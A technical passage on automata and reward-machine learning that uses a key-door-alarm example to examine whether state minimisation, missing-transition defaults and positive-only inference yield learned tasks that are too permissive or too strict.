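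The resulting machine accepts every sequence of k's and d's and nothing else. It is too strict about the alarm, which the learner never saw, because it forbids the alarm everywhere and the true task permits it once the agent is through the door. It is also too permissive about order, because it has lost the rule that the key comes before the door. Forbidding the alarm adds no states, but the prohibition disappears if one accepted trace contains the alarm in a harmless place. Given kdx, for example, the one-state machine gets a loop on x and accepts xkd as well.

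What a missing transition means can matter more than the number of states. Take the three-state machine for the key-door-alarm task with every transition on k and d correct and the three transitions on x missing. The default for x gives these results:

| Default for the alarm | States | Compared with the true task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject, with an uncounted sink | 3 | More restrictive, since it rejects kdx |
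| Ignore the event | 3 | More permissive, since it accepts xkd |
| Let the solver choose among the three states | 3 | Of 27 completions, 9 are more permissive and 18 are incomparable |

All three rows start from the same partly filled machine, with the same number of states, but their errors run in different directions. The choice of how to fill in the missing transitions is easy to overlook. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) includes a proof about how hard it is to find the smallest DFA, which completes a partial machine by defining the missing transitions arbitrarily. This adds no states and is harmless there, because the proof only needs a machine that fits the sample. When a learner is supposed to recover a task, however, the arbitrary choice determines what the task forbids.

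Some researchers measure size in transitions instead. *Transition Complexity of Incomplete DFAs* (2010) argues that this measure is more precise for partial machines, especially when there are many events or most transitions are missing. Forbidding an event takes fewer transitions than permitting it. The one-state machine that forbids the alarm has two transitions, and the one that permits it has three. Counting transitions would break the tie in state count in favour of the stricter machine.

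The software package FlexFringe counts transitions for a related reason. Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022) explain in *FlexFringe* that the package's statistical learners weigh the size of a machine against how well it fits the data. If the learners counted a transition from each state for every possible event, including events that never occur there, each merge would reduce the size by a whole set of transitions, and the learners would be strongly biased toward merging. FlexFringe therefore counts only transitions that occur in the data.

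### States with no label

A sample often contains a long trace without recording whether its shorter beginnings succeed, so the states for those beginnings in the prefix tree have no label. Tools commonly treat each state as accepting, rejecting or unknown. In the merging procedure that Hammerschmidt and colleagues give, a merged state is accepting if either original state was accepting, and rejecting if either was rejecting. The merge fails if one was accepting and the other rejecting. Two unknown states merge into an unknown state.

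When states can be accepting, rejecting or unknown, merging them does not consistently favor acceptance or rejection. Accepted traces stay accepted and rejected traces stay rejected, but unknown traces can become either.

In a small example, the sample labels kd as accepted and d as rejected. The tree has an unknown start state, an unknown state for k, a rejecting state for d and an accepting state for kd. Merging the start state with the state for d makes the start state rejecting and gives it a loop on d. Before the merge, the machine rejected only d and accepted only kd. Afterward, it rejects any number of d's, including none, and accepts kd, dkd, ddkd and so on.

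A plain DFA has no unknown states, so each unknown state must become accepting or rejecting. The smallest complete DFAs over k and d that fit this sample have two states, and there are four of them. Two reject the empty trace and accept k, so the agent succeeds by fetching the key and stopping. The other two accept the empty trace and reject k, so the agent succeeds by doing nothing. The number of states gives no reason to prefer either pair.

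Merging algorithms settle the question through their defaults:

- RPNI, as *Review of Automaton Learning Algorithms with Polynomial Complexity* (2024) describes it, builds its tree from the accepted traces alone and consults the rejected ones only to block merges. An unlabelled state doesn't accept, but nothing stops it from merging with a state that does. On this sample, RPNI merges the state for kd with the start state, and the learned machine accepts the empty trace, kd, kdkd and so on.
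- *Learning Several Languages from Labeled Strings* (2018) describes a version of RPNI in which two states can merge only if both accept or both reject. If a tool applied this check with unlabelled states counted as rejecting, the start state could not merge with the state for kd. The learned machine would accept kd after any number of d's, and it would correctly reject both unfinished beginnings.
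- EDSM leaves a merged state undefined if none of its members has a label, and copies the label in when a labelled state joins. Lang and colleagues give no points for a merge that checks no labels. On this sample all four permissible merges score zero, so whether doing nothing counts as success depends on how the program breaks ties.

*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) separates compressing the sample from generalising it. The tool merges two states of the tree only if they have the same continuations and either the same label or no label. The result accepts exactly the accepted traces, rejects exactly the rejected ones and leaves all others open. One version of the tool treats the two labels alike by building separate machines for the accepted and the rejected traces. A solver then looks for the smallest complete DFA that agrees with both machines, and open traces get a verdict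 only at this stage.

Recording the label of every prefix removes the problem, because every state in the prefix tree then has a label and only the unused transitions are undetermined. Dumitru and colleagues study such samples and show that learning from them amounts to observing a machine's outputs as it runs. Finding the smallest machine is still NP-hard.

### Whether real data supply the lean

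Someone who thinks that minimizing states favors permissive tasks can accept the symmetry and still argue, more narrowly, that the smallest machine errs toward permission in practice, because real data contain few violations and real tasks contain many prohibitions.

The point about data is well supported for software. Verwer and Hammerschmidt note that people store traces of executions that happened and often have no access to traces of what the system must not do. The design of FlexFringe also reflects the problem. It has *sinks*, states that the algorithm never considers for merging. The idea came from an earlier competition with labelled data, where learners needed a "garbage state" that rejects everything that reaches it. Verwer and Hammerschmidt write that without this protection, such states could merge with the rest of the automaton and mix failures with successes. The protection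 covers dead states and has no counterpart for permanent success, which suggests that the loss of prohibitions was the error that mattered to its designers, though it doesn't show how often that error occurs.

In reinforcement learning data, rejected traces can far outnumber accepted ones, because the agent fails often and even the early parts of its successful attempts can be labelled rejected. But most of these rejections show only that the task is not yet complete. Learning a prohibition requires rejections that show the task can never be completed, and those come only from attempts that break the rule and then do everything else right. A sample can be 95 per cent failures and contain no evidence about the alarm, so the share of rejected labels, which drives the calculation for EDSM, is a poor guide to whether a learner will keep a prohibition.

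There is less evidence on how common prohibitions are. The coffee agent that must not break decorations and the train that must keep its doors closed are plausible examples, but their inventors chose them to illustrate a method. Both tasks also include goals, and on goals a learner that minimises states tends to err toward strictness.

Benchmarks don't settle whether state count has a direction either. The Abbadingo organisers labelled each state of their target machines by flipping a fair coin, so a target and its complement were equally likely. Averaged over such targets, a learner that treats the two labels alike must wrongly accept as often as it wrongly rejects, whatever it does on real tasks. Soubki and Heinz tested three state-merging algorithms on 1,140 languages, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected training traces. Some of these languages are defined only by prohibitions,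 such as forbidden sequences of events, and others belong to the complementary classes. Mean accuracy was 0.630 on the prohibitions and 0.628 on the complements, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.510).

This is what we would expect from balanced data given the symmetry, but it is weak evidence about the smallest machines. Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, and the learned machines had more states than the true ones in about three quarters of the runs. Soubki and Heinz also treat a machine with fewer states than the true one as overgeneralising, but having fewer states doesn't show whether it accepts too much or rejects too much. Checking which learned languages contain the true ones would show this, and they leave that to future work.

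A proper test would use real tasks whose true automata are known, with traces that agents or software actually produce. An exact solver would list all the smallest machines for each sample, or draw from them at random if there are too many, so that its tie-breaking doesn't decide the result. The experimenter would classify each machine as more permissive than the true automaton, more restrictive or incomparable, counting only traces that can occur in the environment. Repeating the test with the labels swapped would add no information, since the proof already determines the outcome for complete DFAs. The experimenter would instead vary the share of traces that continue after a violation, the default for unused transitions, and the balance of goals and prohibitions among the tasks. If the machines become less permissive as violations increase, the bias comes from the data. If they stay permissive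 on prohibitions even with many recorded violations, the bias comes from the kind of task, and collecting more failures would help less than stating the prohibitions directly.

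## What changes when the machine outputs rewards

A reward machine outputs a number for every event instead of accepting or rejecting, so its only possible mistake is a wrong number. A learned task therefore can't be too permissive in the way a DFA can, and any claim that small machines are too permissive has to be restated in terms of rewards.

### Merging extends a function

Xu and colleagues adapted RPNI to reward machines and called the result RPNI-RM. It starts from a prefix tree in which every transition is labeled with an event and the reward that followed it. The tree is a partial machine because it maps event traces to reward sequences only for the traces in the sample and their prefixes.

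Two states can merge only if their rewards are equal on every event for which both have a transition. The target states of those transitions then merge as well, under the same condition. As with DFAs, every step of an old run survives the merge, and here it also keeps its reward. A trace on which the machine was already defined therefore keeps its reward sequence, and other traces may gain one, so the merge extends the function.

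Suppose the sample contains two attempts at the key-door-alarm task: kd, with rewards 0 and 1, and d, with reward 0. The tree has four states, reached by the empty trace, k, d and kd.

- Merging the start state with the state for d puts a loop on d at the start. The machine is now also defined on dd, with rewards 0, 0, and on dkd, with rewards 0, 0, 1.
- Merging the start state with the state for k fails, because d gives 0 from one and 1 from the other.
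- Merging the start state with the state for kd succeeds, because no transition leaves the state for kd. The machine now gives kdkd the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1.

Xu and colleagues describe the aim as a machine with fewer states but "more input-output behaviors". But having more behaviours doesn't make the task looser. The first merge above, for example, added one trace that earns a reward and another that earns nothing.

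The merging theorem for DFAs carries over to reward machines in one form. Xu and colleagues translate a reward machine into a DFA that reads event-reward pairs and accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the reward machine produces those rewards for those events. Merging states of a partial reward machine can only enlarge the set of accepted sequences. But once the learner fills in the missing transitions, the machine gives exactly one reward sequence for each event trace, so the set for one complete machine can never strictly contain the set for another.

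*Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) presents a method for learning Moore machines, in which the output depends only on the current state. The method writes each possible output as a string of bits, learns one DFA per bit, and allows a merge only if every DFA stays consistent with the traces. Each merge preserves or enlarges the language of each DFA. But the codes are assigned to outputs arbitrarily, so accepting more strings for a given bit can mean higher outputs or lower ones.

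We can recover an order by comparing rewards. One reward machine *rewards more* than another if its reward is at least as high at every step of every trace, and higher at some step of some trace. The other machine then *rewards less*. Two machines are incomparable if each gives the higher reward somewhere. When rewards are 0 or 1, this means comparing the sets of traces whose last event earns a 1, so "rewards more" is the counterpart of "more permissive".

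The comparison depends on when rewards are given. Suppose a machine outputs a reward of 1 at the second d in dd and 0 afterwards, while the true task gives its reward of 1 at the end of ddkd. The two are incomparable, although both give a total reward of 1 over ddkd. An agent that discounts later rewards would prefer the faulty machine.

The symmetry argument also holds for reward machines. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r, in both the sample and the machine, preserves the fit and the number of states. But a machine that gave higher rewards than the true task now gives lower rewards than the altered task. The state count alone therefore favours neither higher nor lower rewards, so any bias has to come from the rewards in the task and the data.

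### The 256 smallest machines for two attempts

We can count the smallest complete reward machines that fit the same two attempts, kd with rewards 0, 1 and d with reward 0, when the only rewards allowed are 0 and 1. As before, the counts are original arithmetic.

One state can't give both 0 and 1 for d, so the machine needs at least two. Call them "start" and "key". The sample fixes k from start, which must lead to key with reward 0, and it fixes the rewards for d, 0 from start and 1 from key. It leaves these choices:

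- d from start and d from key can each lead to either state, which gives 2 × 2 options.
- x from start, k from key and x from key are entirely unseen. Each has two possible targets and two possible rewards, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 options.

That makes 256 machines, and no two of them compute the same function. They share two faults:

- The alarm is never fatal. From key the agent earns a 1 with d, and from start it does so with kd, so neither state is dead.
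- Every machine pays again after the first success. If d from key leads back to start, the agent earns another 1 with kd. If d stays in key, every further d earns a 1.

In 192 of the machines, tripping the alarm earns a reward of 1 in at least one of the two states, because three of the four ways to set the two alarm rewards include a 1.

All 256 machines therefore give a reward somewhere that the true task does not, so none is stricter than the true task. Of these, 128 also give every reward the true task gives, so they are more permissive. In the other 128, picking up the key a second time sends the agent back to start, so kkd earns no reward, and these machines are incomparable with the true task.

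Repeated rewards are not a problem if every attempt stops at its first reward of 1, because the agent never reaches the point where the machine would output another. The target of d from key therefore doesn't matter, and neither does the target of any other transition that outputs a 1. The 256 machines then reduce to 54 distinct ones, which is also the number of three-state DFAs left for this sample when success ends the attempt. The counts match because stopping at the first reward turns the DFA's accepting state into a transition that outputs a 1 and leaves the rest of the machine unchanged. So 36 of the 54 are again looser than the task, and 18 are incomparable with it.

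Whether an attempt ends at the first success depends on the environment. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, an episode runs for a fixed number of steps, 1,000 in their grid of offices and 400 in their Minecraft-like world, and the learner records the reward at each step. An agent that succeeds early therefore keeps producing data, which can show whether a second success earns a reward.

Another remedy is to restrict the kind of machine, and Xu and colleagues single out a subclass for tasks with sparse rewards. Some states are final, and a transition earns 1 exactly when it enters a final state from a different state. A final state may not lie on any cycle except a loop to itself, so the agent can enter each final state only once and can't collect rewards forever.

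In this subclass the two attempts need three states, because d from key must lead to a final state, and neither start nor key can be that state. Any transition out of the final state would close a cycle, so every event there loops. This leaves 2 options for d from start and 3 for each of the three unseen transitions, which again gives 54 machines. The alarm can't be fatal in any of them, because the final state is the only one from which the agent can't earn any reward, and entering it earns a 1. A fatal alarm therefore requires a fourth state, as it does in a complete DFA.

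### Success and failure can share a state

A fatal alarm needs fewer extra states in a general reward machine. Suppose the agent keeps going after it has opened the door, so that the sample also contains kdd with rewards 0, 1, 0 and kdkd with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0. The state after kd can't be key, because d earns 0 from that state but 1 from key. It can't be start either, because the second kd would then earn a 1. So the machine needs another state, called "finished".

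The four-state DFA for the task has separate "done" and "dead" states because one accepts and the other rejects. In a reward machine, neither state gives any further reward, whatever the agent does next, so a minimal machine merges them. The true task then needs only three states: start, key and finished. The alarm leads from start or key to finished with reward 0, and opening the door with the key leads there with reward 1.

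Having the machine output rewards undoes much of the argument that a learner which minimises states will drop a permanent prohibition. That argument relied on no accepted trace passing through a dead state. In a reward machine, any attempt that continues after its last possible reward passes through one. An agent that succeeds and then keeps acting therefore provides evidence for the dead state, and once that state exists, a prohibition can use it without adding another.

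Published reward machines can use the same terminal state for success and failure and distinguish them only by the rewards on the transitions. In the mining example of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then bring the ore to a market. Selling the ore leads to the same terminal state as stepping on a trap, which ends the attempt with no reward.

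The learner can include a dead state without adding a state, but it doesn't have to. The two longer attempts show that k and d earn 0 in "finished". They don't show where d leads from there, and they rule out only one of the three targets for k. In total, 23,328 three-state machines fit the sample. In 648 of them, or one in 36, "finished" is a dead state. In 18 of those, the alarm earns 0 and leads to the dead state from both "start" and "key", and one of the 18 is the true task.

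Adding the attempts kddd, kddkd, kdkkd, kdxd and kdxkd, which all continue after success, closes the gap. Each has a single reward of 1, at the first d after the key, and together they force every event in the finished state to loop with reward 0. None of them includes an alarm before success. The table shows how the smallest machines change as the sample grows, with each row keeping the attempts from the rows above.

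| Attempts added | States | Smallest machines | With a dead state | Alarm at the start fatal, with reward 0 | Pay more than the task | Pay less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kd, d | 2 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 128 | 0 |
| kdd, kdkd | 3 | 23,328 | 648 | 108 | 2,591 | 4 |
| five attempts that continue after success | 3 | 648 | 648 | 108 | 71 | 4 |
| xkd, all rewards 0 | 3 | 144 | 144 | 108 | 11 | 4 |
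| xd, all rewards 0 | 3 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 11 | 4 |

In every row but the first, the true task is among the machines, and the others are incomparable with it. In the fourth row, after a single failed attempt that includes the alarm, the alarm is fatal at the start in three quarters of the machines. When a learner of complete DFAs was given the same failed attempt, the alarm was fatal in none of its machines, because the alarm could act as a key and three states were still enough.

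The saving disappears if attempts stop at the first reward. Then no attempt visits the finished state, two states fit kd, d and xkd, and the alarm acts as a key again. Only 6 distinct machines remain, the same 6 as for the DFA. The saving also makes the machine less readable, because a single finished state no longer records whether the attempt ended in success or disaster. The subgoal automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues keep these outcomes separate by design. The distinction doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about future reward, but it does to a person reading the machine to find out what the task forbids.

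### What an unseen transition pays

When a transition is missing, a DFA learner has to choose its target state, and a reward-machine learner has to choose its reward as well. Published methods make these choices in quite different ways.

- People who draw reward machines by hand usually leave out the dull transitions and read each missing one as a loop with reward 0. Xu and colleagues follow this convention in their figure of a traffic task, and so does the mining example. Any event that the drawing doesn't mention has no effect, so whoever draws the machine must add each prohibition explicitly.
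- RPNI-RM stops merging when no merge is left to make and then sends every missing transition to a sink, "where the output is fixed but arbitrary".
- Exact solvers treat the missing transitions as free. In the constraints of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, every state must have exactly one target for every event, but only the recorded attempts constrain the rewards. The solver may return any real number for a transition that no attempt used. A later step re-estimates rewards from the observed ones, and for such a transition there are none.
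- Toro Icarte and colleagues set each reward to the average of those observed on the transition, with a small constant added to the denominator. A transition without observations has a numerator of 0 and so gets the reward 0. Its target remains open.

To compare these defaults, we can start with the correct three-state machine, keep all its transitions on k and d, and remove one kind of event, either the alarm or a bell (b) that has no effect on the task.

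| Default for the missing event | Alarm missing | Bell missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop, reward 0 | Pays more, since xkd earns a 1 | The true task |
| Sink, reward 0 | The true task | Pays less, since bkd earns nothing |
| Sink, reward 1 at every step | Pays more | Pays more |
| Solver's choice of target and of reward 0 or 1 | Of 216 completions, 215 pay more and 1 is the true task | Of 216 completions, 23 pay more, 3 pay less, 189 are incomparable and 1 is the true task |

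Giving every unseen event a loop with reward 0 permits all of those events, while sending them to a sink with reward 0 forbids them all. Neither choice is right in general, and neither depends on how many states the machine has.

The alarm column differs from the result for DFAs. A DFA that rejected everything after an unseen alarm was too strict, because the true task accepts kdx. With a reward machine, the agent has already received its reward of 1 when the alarm sounds in kdx, so sending the alarm to a sink loses nothing. The solver's errors in this column can only make the reward too high, because the true reward after an alarm is always 0, the lowest available. The same is true of every event that ruins a task whose rewards are 0 and 1, and this is the best reason to expect learned reward machines to be too generous. It depends on the scale of the rewards, though. If the task gave 1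 at every step until the alarm and 0 afterwards, errors on unseen steps before the alarm could only make the reward too low.

RPNI-RM can be too strict and too permissive at once. On the two attempts kd and d, it merges the tree into two states, start and key, with d from key leading back to start. The missing transitions (x from start, and k and x from key) go to the sink, which gives the machine a third state, one more than the smallest consistent machine needs. If the sink's fixed reward is 0, the agent can earn nothing more after tripping the alarm, which it never did in the data, or after a second k in a row. Yet the machine gives a reward of 1 for every repetition of kd. The sink's reward is arbitrary, and if it were 1 instead, tripping the alarm would be the fastest way to earn reward.

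A wrong reward of this kind can affect the agent before it tries the transition. Q-learning for reward machines updates the value function of every machine state after each step. Xu and colleagues use the environment's reward for the machine's current state and the hypothesis machine's reward for all the others. So if the hypothesis machine wrongly rewards the alarm in the state "key", the agent's estimate of the value of tripping the alarm with the key in hand rises as soon as it has tripped the alarm once without the key.

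Giantamidis and Tripakis complete their Moore machines with loops, and each loop repeats the output of its state. If that output is a reward and the state after kd outputs 1, every unseen event after success gives another reward of 1. If the output instead records whether the task is complete, the loops are correct, because a completed task stays complete. The subclass of Xu and colleagues avoids the problem because its loops never give a reward.

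### Penalties

So far, every reward has been 0 or 1, and the alarm has affected rewards only through its consequences. Many designers would instead give the alarm a negative reward, which changes what can be learned from one attempt.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 each time it trips the alarm, so the attempt x, in which it trips the alarm and gives up, has reward −1. A learner with accept and reject labels can merge the state after x with the start state and ignore the alarm. A reward-machine learner can't ignore it, because the transition on x from the start must output −1, but that transition can still lead back to the start. The penalty reflects only the alarm's immediate effect on reward, so the learner still needs attempts such as xkd to find out whether the alarm also rules out later success.

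Merging spreads a penalty just as it spreads a reward. If the learner merges the state after kd with the start state, the machine gives kdx the rewards 0, 1, −1, although no attempt included an alarm after success. Fewer states make this learned task stricter. A machine with more states would have more states in which the agent has never tripped the alarm, and the default would set the alarm's reward in each of them. A default of 0 would leave the alarm unpenalized there, so with penalties the larger machine may drop part of a prohibition.

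Penalties also keep states apart. In the second test environment of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, and it receives a penalty for breaking the sequence. In a simplified version with only these four actions, a sale at the right time gives a reward of 1. If the agent always follows the order, each action gets the same reward every time, so a one-state machine fits the data. That machine gives a reward of 1 for selling even if nothing has been planted. If the data also include penalties for the wrong actions at each stage, no two stages can merge, because the action that is right at one stage is penalized at the other. The one-state machine fails because its data contain no mistakes, and a DFA learned only from successes fails for the same reason.

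Noisy rewards weaken this protection. The method in that paper counts a transition as consistent if each observed reward lies within a known noise bound of the transition's expected reward, so one transition can cover observed rewards that differ by up to twice the bound. If the bound is 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 fits on a transition whose reward is otherwise 0, and the machine needs no separate state for the rule behind the penalty. The paper excludes such cases by assuming that two reward distributions that fit inside one interval of that width have the same mean. A designer who wants a learner to keep a prohibition should therefore make the penalty large relative to the noise.

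### A reward at every step

Even without penalties, a sequence of rewards gives more information than a single verdict at the end. Giantamidis and Tripakis point out that one Moore machine trace with n inputs is equivalent to n + 1 labelled examples, one for each prefix, including the empty one. A reward machine has no output before the first event, so its trace provides n examples.

The difference matters most when the sample contains only successes. A DFA learner given only the fact that dkd succeeded can use one state and accept everything. A reward-machine learner also receives the rewards 0, 0, 1. Because d gave reward 0 the first time and 1 the second, one state is impossible. A single successful attempt can therefore rule out the loosest machine, but only if it includes a useful mistake, such as trying d before k. The attempt kd, with rewards 0, 1, still fits a one-state machine that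 gives reward 1 for every d, so the learned task doesn't require the key.

Longer attempts don't solve the problem by themselves. An attempt of 1,000 steps yields 1,000 labels, but if the rewards are sparse, nearly all of them are zeros, and a zero after the alarm looks like any other zero. The labels are informative about the alarm only if the agent then fetches the key and tries the door.

The extra labels do not make the smallest machine easy to find either. The hardness result of Dumitru and colleagues extends to Mealy machines, even when the sample is a single run with two possible events and two possible outputs. With several runs, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a machine whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest machine's size.

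### When the smallest machine has the right rewards

The smallest machine can reproduce every reward and still be the wrong one to learn, as in the cookie environment of Toro Icarte and colleagues. A hallway connects an orange room, which contains a button, to the green and blue rooms where a cookie can appear. After eating a cookie, the agent may press the button again. The events record which room the agent is in, whether a cookie is there, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie.

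Three machines describe this task:

- The smallest machine has one state and only pays for cookies.
- A machine with three states tells the agent what to do next: press the button, look in the blue room, or look in the green room.
- A machine with four states keeps track of what the agent can know: there is no cookie, the cookie is in one of the two rooms, it is in the green room, or it is in the blue room.

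All three machines define the same reward signal. Repeated rewards are also correct here, because the task starts over after each cookie. The one-state machine is not loose by any measure used so far.

In the hallway, the smallest machine that correctly imitates the reward signal still gives the agent no memory. The view there never changes, so the agent has to act the same way before and after pressing the button. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 conference paper by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, raises this objection to methods that look for that machine. The journal version adds more ways to search for a reward machine.

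They instead look for a machine that helps predict what the agent will see next. They call a machine *perfect* if the current observation, the machine's state and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history would. Testing this directly takes a lot of computation, so their learner uses a simpler measure. For each machine state and current observation, it collects the set of observations that ever came next in the data. It then minimises the logarithm of that set's size, summed over all steps in the data.

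A rough calculation shows how this favours extra states. From the hallway the agent can next see five things: the orange room, the blue room with or without a cookie, or the green room with or without a cookie. A one-state machine therefore incurs a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61 each time the agent leaves the hallway. Once a four-state machine has recorded that the cookie is in the green room, only three possibilities remain: orange, blue without a cookie, and green with one. The penalty falls to log 3 ≈ 1.10. It is the same when the machine has recorded that there is no cookie.

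This objective limits the number of states only by a maximum that the user sets. It doesn't use the rewards, which the learner fills in afterwards from averages. The method thus drops the fewest-states rule, but a machine chosen for prediction can still be wrong about an alarm that the agent never tripped, because an event that never occurred adds nothing to any of the sets.

The cookie case also shows that we can infer only so much from the size of a learned reward machine, because an extra state may represent either a rule of the task, such as a fatal alarm, or a fact about the environment, such as where the cookie is. A learner that minimises the number of states while matching the rewards keeps the first kind if the data require it, but never keeps the second kind just to record the fact. Losing the second kind is harmless when the agent fully observes the environment, because it can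 see those facts directly.

### How far reward machines differ

Reward machines differ from DFAs less than the change of output suggests. If every attempt stops at its first reward, the smallest reward machines for the key-door-alarm task have the same errors as the smallest DFAs, in the same numbers. If attempts continue after a reward, a permanent prohibition takes fewer states to represent, and the smallest machine is more likely to keep one after a single informative failure. Reward machines also add a new difficulty, which is deciding the reward on a transition that the agent has never used. Where 0 is both the usual reward and the lowest one, mistakes about a forbidden event make the learned task too generous. Where the task has penalties, merging states can make it too strict.

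## Whether a learned task should be as tight or as loose as possible

When the data fit both a strict task and a loose one, researchers disagree about which a learner should prefer. Those who infer tasks from successful examples alone want the tightest task that fits. Others, who design tasks for agents or study learning in general, want the loosest. Both sides appeal to simplicity. *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* measures complexity by inclusion, so when one language contains another, the smaller one counts as simpler. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) proposes the opposite rule: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

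### Successes can correct a strict guess but not a loose one

The preference for tightness starts from Gold's 1967 theorem about learning from accepted traces alone. Gold called such data a *text*, in which every accepted trace eventually appears and no others do. He compared it with an *informant*, which eventually presents every trace with its label.

The difficulty disappears, even under the rule of fewest states, when an informant keeps supplying labels of both kinds. Only finitely many machines have no more states than the true one. Any of them that accepts a different language disagrees with the true task on some trace, and the informant eventually presents that trace. From some point on, every smallest consistent machine accepts exactly the right language. The argument for adding a preference for tightness therefore applies only when the data lack failures.

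Linguists took up the theorem because children seem to learn their grammar mostly from correct sentences. As Johnson (2004) describes, many have argued from it that if nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, an innate mechanism must keep them from settling on a language more expressive than the one around them. Johnson notes that views differ about what the theorem shows.

In 1985, the computational linguist Robert Berwick formulated a simple version of such a mechanism, the *subset principle*. If one possible language contains another and both fit the evidence, the learner should guess the smaller. Suppose a learner of the key-door-alarm task guesses that only kd succeeds. A later success such as dkd contradicts the guess, and the learner loosens it. If the learner instead guesses that every trace succeeds, no later success can contradict the guess.

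The principle of choosing the tightest task never generalises on its own, because a DFA can accept any finite set of traces and nothing else, so the tightest task that fits a sample is always the sample itself. The principle is useful only when the candidate tasks are restricted. The restriction proposed for grammar is innate, while researchers learning automata have limited the number of states.

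### Why random successes favour the smaller task

In 2001, the cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths gave another reason for tightness, which they called the *size principle*. If examples are random draws from the true set, a hypothesis that allows N possibilities gives each example a probability of 1/N, and m independent examples a probability of 1/Nᵐ. A hypothesis that allows fewer possibilities therefore gives the observed examples a higher probability, and its advantage grows exponentially with m.

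The key-door-alarm task shows the effect. Compare the true task with a looser one that ignores the alarm, and count the accepted traces of up to four events. (This arithmetic, like the rest in this section, is original unless a source is named.)

- The true task accepts 1 trace of two events, 5 of three events and 18 of four events, which makes 24.
- The looser task accepts 1, 7 and 33, which makes 41.

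Suppose the sample consists of random successes from the true task. Each success has a probability of 1/24 under the true task and 1/41 under the looser one, so each favours the true task by a factor of 41/24, or about 1.7. After ten successes the factor is about 212. A learner that began with odds of 20 to 1 for the looser task would end with odds of more than 10 to 1 for the true task, even though it had seen no failures.

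The minimum message length principle combines this advantage with a preference for small machines. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) defines the message length for a hypothesis h as the number of bits needed to write down h, plus −log₂ P(E|h), the number needed to write down the examples E for a reader who already knows h. Each example takes more bits under a looser hypothesis because more possibilities remain open.

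To apply this to the example, let a machine with n states cost one bit per state for its verdict and log₂ n bits for the target of each transition. The accept-everything machine then costs 1 bit, the three-state machine that ignores the alarm costs about 17, and the true four-state machine costs 28. Each success costs 6.9 bits under the first machine (121 traces have four events or fewer), 5.4 under the second and 4.6 under the third. If we compare just these three machines, the cheapest is:

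- the accept-everything machine for up to 10 successes
- the machine that ignores the alarm for 11 to 13 successes
- the true machine from 14 successes on

A different code would move these points, but the learner would still start loose and tighten as successes accumulate. It adds the dead state even though no failure requires it.

All of this assumes that successes are random draws from everything the task allows, but an agent's successes come from its own habits. Suppose the alarm sits in a corner and the agent trips it early in only 1 per cent of its attempts. If the alarm is harmless, 99 per cent of successes contain no early alarm, and if it is fatal, all of them do. Each success without an early alarm then favours the strict task by only 100 to 99, so it takes about 530 successes to reach the odds that ten successes gave before.

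The assumption of random draws can also mislead a learner badly. A trained agent tends to repeat its best route, so its last ten successes may all be kd. Those ten repetitions would favour "only kd succeeds" over the true task by a factor of 24¹⁰, or about 60 trillion. The learner would conclude that trying the door first ruins the attempt, when the agent had only stopped doing it.

### Tightness within a limit on states

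*Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* combines the subset principle with a size limit. Given a set of successes and a number n, the learner looks for a DFA with at most n states that accepts every success. The DFA must be *language-minimal*, meaning that no other DFA within the size limit accepts every success and has a strictly smaller language.

Roy and colleagues find one by starting at the loose end. Their first guess is the one-state machine that accepts everything, and at each step they ask a solver for a machine that meets four conditions:

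1. It is a valid DFA with n states.
2. It accepts every success in the sample.
3. It rejects every trace that the current guess rejects.
4. It also rejects at least one trace that the current guess accepts. A trace of at most n² events is always enough to show this, so the solver has a finite search.

If such a machine exists, it becomes the new guess. If none exists, the current guess is language-minimal and the search stops.

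With kd as the only success and a limit of three states, the solver might move from "every trace" to "every trace that ends in d", then to "any number of k's, then one d". The search ends there because no three-state machine that accepts kd accepts a strict subset of these traces. The agent still doesn't need the key, because the learned task accepts d with no k before it. The solver could instead have reached "k, then any number of d's" or "kd repeated any number of times, including none", which are also language-minimal. As with the fewest-states rule, the solver's arbitrary choices can decide the result.

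The limit n controls how far the learner generalises. This table lists one language-minimal task for each value of n when the only success is kd.

| Limit on states | A language-minimal task | Compared with the true task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every trace | More permissive |
| 2 | Traces that end in an odd number of d's | Incomparable, since it accepts d and rejects kdk |
| 3 | Any number of k's, then one d | Incomparable, since it accepts d and rejects dkd |
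| 4 or more | Only kd | More restrictive |

The learner ignores its data at n = 1 and memorises them at n = 4. The true task has four states, so even a learner that knows the right size infers far too strict a task from one success. Roy and colleagues limit the number of states to prevent overfitting and keep the machine readable, and the abstract of *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* describes this limit as setting "the degree of approximation".

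The learner recovers with more successes. The abstract also states that the two changes together make the problem identifiable in the limit, meaning the learner settles on the right language after finitely many examples. This is because only finitely many DFAs have at most n states. If one of them rejects a trace that the true task accepts, that trace eventually appears among the successes and rules it out. The remaining machines all accept the whole true task, and the tightest of them is the true task. This works for any n at least as large as the number of states the true task needs, though a larger n leaves more machines to eliminate. If n is too small, the true task isn't among the candidates.

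A result from Bordais and Neider implies how many successes are enough to learn the true task. They show that a machine of at most n states is language-minimal if it accepts the fewest possible traces of up to 2n − 2 events, using a known theorem that two such machines accept the same language if they agree on all traces of up to that length. A learner that minimises this count therefore finds the true task once its sample contains every success of up to 2n − 2 events. For the key-door-alarm task with n = 4, that is all 261 successes of up to six events. With this sample the learner needs no failures, though a smaller sample may also be enough.

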